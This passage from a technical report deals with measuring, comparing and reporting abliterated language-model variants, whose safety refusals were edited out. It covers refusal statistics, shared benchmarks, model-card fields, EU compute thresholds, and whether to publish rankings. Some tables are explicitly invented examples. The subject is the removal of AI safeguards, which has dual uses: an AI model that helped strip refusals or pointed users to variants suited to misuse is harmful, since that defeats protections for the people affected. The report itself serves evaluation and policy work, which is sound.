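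Each variant's position on the plot is uncertain. If the results are treated as independent, the 4-point gap in compliance between the top two variants has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 8.5 points, so their order on that axis is unsettled. The variant that scored 89.8% would have scored 76.5% under keyword matching and come third. The 0.2-point difference in MMLU-Pro between the bottom two rows is well within the noise, so one of them might dominate the other in a larger test. A good plot would show error bars for each variant on both axes.

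Dominance also depends on which ability is on the second axis. The variant with 81.0% compliance is undominated on MMLU-Pro, but it would be dominated on the sarcasm test, where it lost 16.9 points and the variant with 85.8% compliance gained 0.6. Someone who needs several abilities has to look at several plots, or count a variant as dominated only if another does at least as well on all of those abilities.

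First-token KL divergence is a poor substitute for measuring capability directly. Across 56 edited models in Young's study, it had essentially no correlation with the change in benchmark scores (−0.03). Divergence measured over the original model's full answers to harmless prompts had a somewhat stronger correlation (−0.48) but still left most of the variation unexplained.

A maker can also move along the trade-off by allowing a larger change to the model. When Young raised the limit on first-token divergence from 0.1 to 0.2, the best candidate that the optimisation-based method had found for the newer Qwen model went from 63 development refusals to 21, while the count for the newer Mistral model stayed at 6. Each published variant is thus one point on a curve, and the ranking of two methods can depend on which points someone compares. In three of Young's four larger pairs, changing the limit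 changed whether the optimisation-based method worked better on the newer model. These counts come from the flawed development prompts, so they show that the comparison is unstable but not which result is right.

### The case for a shared benchmark

Both makers could have avoided most of the difficulty in comparing cards A and B by using the same benchmark, with the same prompts, labelling, precision and capability tasks. Differences between the variants' scores would then depend much less on how each maker ran the tests.

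The closest existing work is *TamperBench* (2026), an open-source toolkit that applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models and measures the results with common refusal and capability tests, including StrongREJECT and MMLU-Pro. It is designed to measure how well models withstand tampering, so it doesn't rank variants that other people have published. Whether base models resisted tampering better or worse than models with further training depended on the model family, with opposite results for Llama 3 and Qwen3. If separate teams had tested the two families in their own ways, readers couldn't have told whether the models or the tests caused this reversal.

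One objection is that makers would tune their variants to the benchmark, for example by giving an automated tool its prompts to search on. A variant would then score well on those prompts but perhaps no better than before on others. Private prompts, like those of the UGI leaderboard, prevent this but leave outsiders unable to check the test. An operator could ease that problem by publishing a sample of the prompts, along with a hash of the full set so that nobody can change it unnoticed, and by releasing the prompts after retiring them.

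Private prompts can leak, but the risk is lower for open-weight models than for closed ones because the tester can run a variant on a private machine without sending the prompts to its maker. This protection fails if the judge is a commercial model on someone else's server. Scores also leak information. A maker who submits 50 versions and publishes the best has used the private set for selection without seeing the prompts. Limiting the number of submissions would help, and so would keeping back some prompts for a final score that makers can't use to improve their variants.

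Periodically replacing the test prompts deals with both leaks and training to the test, but old and new scores can then no longer be compared directly. The operator can correct for this by running the original model and a few older variants on both editions. If all their refusal rates are 6 points higher on the new prompts, the new edition is harder by roughly that amount. The correction is approximate because variants won't all respond to new prompts in the same way.

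Saturation is harder to solve. Of the 32 edited versions of Young's larger models, 15 refused none of the 200 malicious-code requests, so those requests could not rank the 15. A larger prompt set helps somewhat, since no refusals in 972 prompts would put the upper Wilson limit at 0.4%, compared with 6.9% for card B. Once both variants have limits that low, the difference in refusal matters little to any user, and a benchmark could reasonably report them as tied on refusal. It would then distinguish them by capability and by whether their responses are complete and useful.

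The strongest objection to a single ranking is that makers have different purposes. Perplexity and Microsoft wanted DeepSeek-R1 to discuss Chinese politics, and Microsoft also wanted it to refuse more of certain other requests. One of the 12 variants that Abliterlitics tested complied with 24 of 67 cybercrime requests, compared with 7 for the original, but its compliance in most other categories stayed close to the original's. Its overall compliance rate of 23.8% would put it last in a ranking by fewest refusals, even though a narrow change may be what its maker wanted.

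The mix of topics can also change the order of variants in the middle of a ranking. A quarter of the HarmBench requests in that comparison ask for copyrighted text. One variant complied with 24% of these and 96% of the rest, which gave it 78.0% overall and fifth place. Another complied with 77% of the copyright requests and 82% of the rest, which gave it 81.0% overall and third place. Without the copyright requests, the first variant would move to second place and the other would drop to sixth. A security researcher and a company worried about copyright would have good reason to use different rankings.

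These objections count against a permanent table that gives each variant a single score. They count much less against a common test that reports each category separately, includes both refusal and capability, and lets readers decide how much each result matters. Someone who cares only about political questions could look at just that category, and the comparison would still be fair because every variant had answered the same prompts.

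### Cards A and B on one test

A tester can compare just two variants without a benchmark organisation. Suppose the tester downloads A and B and runs both at 16 bits on 500 harmful prompts that neither maker used, with the same settings and the same judge model. The original model refuses 410 of them. The invented results for the variants are as follows.

| | B refuses | B complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
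| A refuses | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| A complies | 40 | 420 | 460 |
| Total | 65 | 435 | 500 |

A refuses 8% of the prompts and B refuses 13%, the reverse of the order on their model cards. They differ on 55 prompts, of which B alone refuses 40 and A alone refuses 15. By McNemar's test, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 500 tries. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 2 to 8 percentage points, so A very probably refuses less often than B on prompts like these.

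Now suppose A lost 4 points on MMLU-Pro and B lost 1, with margins of error of about 1 point each. Neither variant is better on both measures. Someone would prefer A if they valued a point on MMLU-Pro at less than about 1.7 points of refusal, and B if they valued it at more. This result applies only to the two files that the tester ran. To credit maker A's method with the 5-point advantage, the tester would have to repeat both methods with several seeds and see whether the advantage remained.

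## What a comparable report contains

Most guidance on reporting AI test results covers one model at a time, but a claim about a variant is about how it differs from the original. A maker could therefore follow all the guidance described here and still leave out the original's refusal rate. The guidance includes many of the fields a good report needs, but testers have to add the ones specific to altered models.

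### Model cards and result fields

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in a 2019 paper. Hugging Face's guide for uploaders, *Model Cards*, recommends that a card describe the model, its intended uses and limitations, its training and its evaluation results. Uploaders can publish a model without a card or leave sections out, according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*.

A card can begin with machine-readable fields. One field lists the model the upload derives from, and another gives its relationship to that model as adapter (a small add-on file), finetune, merge or quantized. The site infers the relationship if the uploader doesn't state it. None of the four terms describes abliteration, so readers can't separate abliterated variants from fine-tuned ones by filtering on relationship, and the maker has to name the method in the card's text.

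Hugging Face also encourages publishers of quantised versions to link to the source model and document differences in performance. This is close to what a comparable report needs, but it covers only compression. A compressed copy that correctly names the variant as its source is two links away from the original, so a reader may be unable to trace it back if the variant's maker deletes the repository.

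Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes a newer feature, still marked as work in progress, that displays a score on both the model's page and the benchmark's leaderboard. An entry needs only a dataset, a task and a value. It could therefore list a refusal rate of 0.09 without the judge model, the precision or the original model's score, although the tester can add a note about the setup.

The feature could still help with variants, because a tester can propose a result for someone else's model. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub*, badges distinguish community-provided results from verified ones. Verification means the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a particular evaluation program. It doesn't show whether the maker had used the test prompts to choose the edit.

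### A shared format for results

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) presents a common file format for test results and a public repository covering 22,235 models. It uses LLaMA 65B to show why these are needed: the model scored 63.7 on MMLU with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another. That gap is larger than most losses testers have measured in abliterated models.

Version 0.2.2 of the format requires the source of the result, the evaluation program, the model, the test data, the score, and how to interpret it. Generation settings and measures of uncertainty are optional. The format has no top-level field for an original model, and contributors can't add top-level fields. A tester can file separate records for the original and the variant, but has to explain the connection in a field for additional details.

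The format's documentation lists refusals, along with timeouts and software faults, as examples of errors that can affect a response. This makes sense for a mathematics test, but a refusal test measures refusals, so anyone who filters out responses with errors before calculating a rate could remove the responses they meant to count. The format also records whether a lower score is better, and for refusals of harmful requests, a variant's maker and a safety auditor would give opposite answers.

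Batzner and colleagues kept the required fields to a minimum so that the repository could accept older, incomplete results. This left the service that ran the model unreported or unknown for about 99% of the runs. A record can therefore be valid but lack the details needed to compare it with others.

The most useful part for variants is an optional file with one row per prompt. Each row can include a hash of the prompt and its reference answer. With these hashes, a reader can match questions across two models and run a paired test without the maker's help. The repository also holds results from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has closed, so some older variants and originals may already have matching capability scores.

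EvalEval, the project behind the format, gives a verified checkmark to results that an organisation submits through its own Hugging Face account. The checkmark confirms who submitted the results, and Hugging Face's verified badge concerns where the test ran, but neither is evidence that the test was good.

### Guidance for testers

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. A reader gives a developer's report 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 for each it partly satisfies and 0 for the rest. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. STREAM covers what newly deployed models can do, not how often a variant refuses or how it differs from its original. The grading method would be easy to apply to variants' model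 cards, but a simple total would give a missing file hash the same weight as a missing description of the prompts.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted broader, voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft as focusing on capabilities, though many of its practices also apply to other behaviour. The draft encourages testers to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, and to qualify their claims.

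The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, noting that a system with a 70% success rate may fail on the same tasks every time or on different ones in each run. The distinction matters just as much for refusals. With only one response per prompt, a report can't show whether a variant with a 10% refusal rate always refuses the same tenth of prompts or refuses every prompt one time in ten. In the second case, a user could nearly always get an answer by asking again.

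Another comment, The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), recommends that NIST recognise behavioural safety as a separate area of evaluation, which would make refusal more central to the guidance. Voluntary standards can also be useful. NIST's separate draft on AI documentation is voluntary, but a claim to conform to it is valid only if the work meets its requirements, so a maker who claimed conformity would give readers something definite to check.

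The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, built its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) on the NIST draft. The document excludes refusal testing and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It treats refusals mainly as an obstacle, and notes that a tester who wants to find the limit of a model's ability may need to reword prompts to reduce them. When a variant is compared with its original, the two models no longer get the same test if the tester rewords prompts only for the original, but leaving the prompts unchanged can let refusals lower the original's capability score, as on the UGI leaderboard.

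Two of the Network's recommendations apply directly here. Testers should score all the models they compare by the same criteria and check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

The closest guidance for reporting on a variant is *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation department (ISED). It recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation, and disclosure of the judge model's version and instructions, the extent of human checking and any conflict of interest. It uses refusal counting as its example of a task in which a judge model can make systematic errors. But because it covers evaluations of all kinds, it doesn't specify what to report about the original model.

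### The legal position of modifiers in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and someone who modifies such a model can become the provider of a new one. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on when this happens. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), it happens when the modification causes a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the Act's term for large-scale dangers posed by the most capable models. One indication of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

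If a modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

Abliteration uses far less computation than even the lower threshold. Young's optimisation-based searches on larger models took a median of 81 minutes on one data-centre processor. On the generous assumption that the processor performed 10¹⁵ operations per second throughout, a search of that length would have used about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold of 3.3 × 10²² is nearly 7,000 times as high.

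Most fine-tuning also falls below the threshold. By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so an 8-billion-parameter variant would have to be trained on roughly 700 billion tokens to reach it. Microsoft used 350,000 examples for its DeepSeek variant. In a dataset of that size, each example would have to average about 2 million tokens to reach that total.

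It is less clear whether computation is the only test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold. It still gave that threshold in April 2026. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), an article on the blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes a case-by-case assessment in which exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption. On that reading, a regulator could argue that removing a very capable model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, even if the edit took little computation.

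The FAQ is the Commission's own explanation and the more definite of the two, so the maker of a typical abliterated variant probably has no provider duties under these rules. The original model's licence and ordinary criminal law still apply. The compute threshold is poorly suited to abliteration, because abliteration can change a model's behaviour a great deal with very little computation.

Even a modifier who crosses the threshold might not produce a comparable report. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a modifier who becomes a provider must supply documentation, a summary of training data and a copyright policy, all limited to the modification. Modifiers of models with systemic risk also take on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. The overview doesn't mention a duty to publish refusal rates or a comparison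 with the original model.

### A completed report form

The form below describes an invented variant of an invented 8-billion-parameter chat model. The last column names the guidance that supports each field. "Inferred" marks fields, or parts of fields, that follow from the measurement problems described in earlier sections. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
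| Purpose | To measure the change in refusals and the loss of ability caused by the edit | ISED |
| Tester | The variant's maker | Batzner and colleagues; ISED |
| Original | Name and revision; 16 bits | Hugging Face for the name; ISED for the version |
| Variant | Name, revision and a hash of every file; 16 bits | ISED for the version; hashes inferred |
| Alteration | Abliteration with a named tool and version; best of 100 candidate edits | Inferred |
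| Running conditions | Same program, template, system prompt and 1,024-token limit for both models; greedy decoding | ISED; matching inferred |
| Harmful prompts | 600 in English: 400 from public sets and 200 written by the tester | ISED |
| Harmless prompts | 250 in English from a public over-refusal set | ISED; separate set inferred |
| Overlap with the prompts behind the edit | 11 matches, replaced before testing | Inferred |
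| Labelling | Open-weight judge model; version and instructions attached | ISED |
| Human check | Judge wrong on 11 of 100 responses where it disagreed with keyword matching, and on 1 of 50 where it agreed | The Network; ISED; choice of sample inferred |
| Harmful prompts refused | Original 82.0% (78.7 to 84.9); variant 9.0% (7.0 to 11.6) | ISED for intervals; original's rate inferred |
| Change in refusals | −73.0 points (−76.7 to −69.3), paired | Inferred |
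| Variant's refusals by source | Public sets 5.0% (3.3 to 7.6); tester's prompts 17.0% (12.4 to 22.8) | Inferred |
| Harmless prompts refused | Original 18.0% (13.7 to 23.2); variant 3.2% (1.6 to 6.2) | ISED for intervals; original's rate inferred |
| Incomplete responses to harmful prompts | Reached the token limit: original 6%, variant 22%; none empty or repetitive | Inferred |
| GSM8K, 1,319 problems | 84.0% to 82.0%: −2.0 points (−3.5 to −0.4) | Batzner and colleagues for scores; paired difference inferred |
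| MMLU-Pro, 1,000 questions | 52.0% to 51.2%: −0.8 points (−2.8 to +1.2) | As for GSM8K |
| HumanEval, 164 tasks | 73.2% to 68.9%: −4.3 points (−10.0 to +1.4) | As for GSM8K |
| Divergence on harmless prompts | First token 0.06; full answers 0.04 per token | Inferred |
| Repeats | One search with one seed; one response per prompt | Inferred |
| Known gaps | No other languages, longer conversations, long tasks or compressed copies | ISED |

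The two divergence figures come from different calculations. The first is the KL divergence that automated tools report. For the second, Young takes the original's answers to harmless prompts and measures how probable each model finds them:

divergence per token = average of (log probability under the original − log probability under the variant)

A value of zero means that, on average, the variant finds the original's answers as probable as the original does.

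The model refused 5.0% of the prompts from the public sets and more than three times that share of the tester's own prompts. A maker could advertise the lower rate, but a buyer whose requests resemble the tester's prompts should expect more refusals.

The human check matters more than its position in the table suggests. Suppose the judge and keyword matching disagreed on 110 of the variant's 600 responses to harmful prompts. At the error rates in the form, the judge would have mislabelled about 12 of those and about 10 of the other 490. If all 22 errors went in the same direction, the true refusal rate on these prompts would be between about 5% and 13%. The interval of 7.0% to 11.6% doesn't include this uncertainty. One error in 50 is also too few to estimate the judge's error rate well, so the judge could have made considerably more mistakes.

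The maker can report a small loss in mathematics but can't claim that programming ability is unchanged. A defensible summary for the top of the card would be: "On 600 English prompts, these files refused 9.0%, against 82.0% for the original. They scored 2 points lower on GSM8K, and we cannot rule out a loss of up to 10 points on HumanEval." The summary describes only the files, not the method, because the maker ran only one search.

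Some makers will skip parts of the form because completing it takes time. The original model's results on the same prompts should be the last part they omit, since every comparison in the form depends on them.

### What to publish and what to withhold

Detailed results let buyers and defenders check what makers claim. For example, Young had to test a variant and publish the result to correct its maker's count of zero refusals. Developers also need such results to learn whether new safety training survives editing.

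A public ranking could direct people to the best model for misuse. The variants are already public and their model cards advertise low refusal rates, but those claims are unreliable. A trustworthy ranking by refusal and ability would remove that uncertainty, and separate scores for each topic could even identify the best variant for writing malware. But honest readers need the same topic scores to find a variant that suits their purpose.

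It is unclear how much a ranking would help a malicious user. Someone with simple requests can download a few variants and try them in an afternoon, so a ranking would save little effort. It would help more with specialist tasks, where the user can't judge the answers.

ISED recommends transparency by default, with exceptions for dangerous test data, methods of attack and questions that developers might train on. It suggests sharing different levels of detail with the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer of the system. For a variant, however, detailed findings should go to the developer of the original model, because the variant's maker could use a list of the remaining refusals to remove them.

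Young published the study's code, run logs and configurations, along with 41 of the 46 edited models from the main study and its controls. Young withheld the five made from Gemma 2 27B and did not release the ten from repeat runs. The published files let others check the measurements directly, but 41 working models also aid misuse more directly than a table of refusal rates would. Withholding the other five probably prevents little misuse, since the original model and the editing tool are both public.

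Testers can also publish the label for each response and keep the text of harmful answers private. Outsiders could then recalculate the rates, intervals and paired tests, but they couldn't check the judge's labels. An independent second tester could check them by labelling a confidential sample of the responses. The per-prompt file in *Every Eval Ever* requires both the prompt and the response, so a tester who withholds text would have to insert placeholders or publish only the summary record. Responses to harmless prompts pose little risk, so testers can publish them in full.

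Another option is to publish a verdict on a maker's claim without ranking variants. If a model card lists a refusal rate under 5%, the tester could report whether the rate stays under 5% on a described set of held-out prompts. This would be enough for a buyer checking one card, and it would give a malicious user less help in choosing among variants.

Restricting access makes sense for the most sensitive details, such as scores for weapons or malware requests. But someone has to decide who qualifies, and independent researchers may find it hard to get access, even though they and volunteers do much of the testing of variants. A tester should therefore restrict only the topic scores and responses that could cause harm, and publish the rest of the form.
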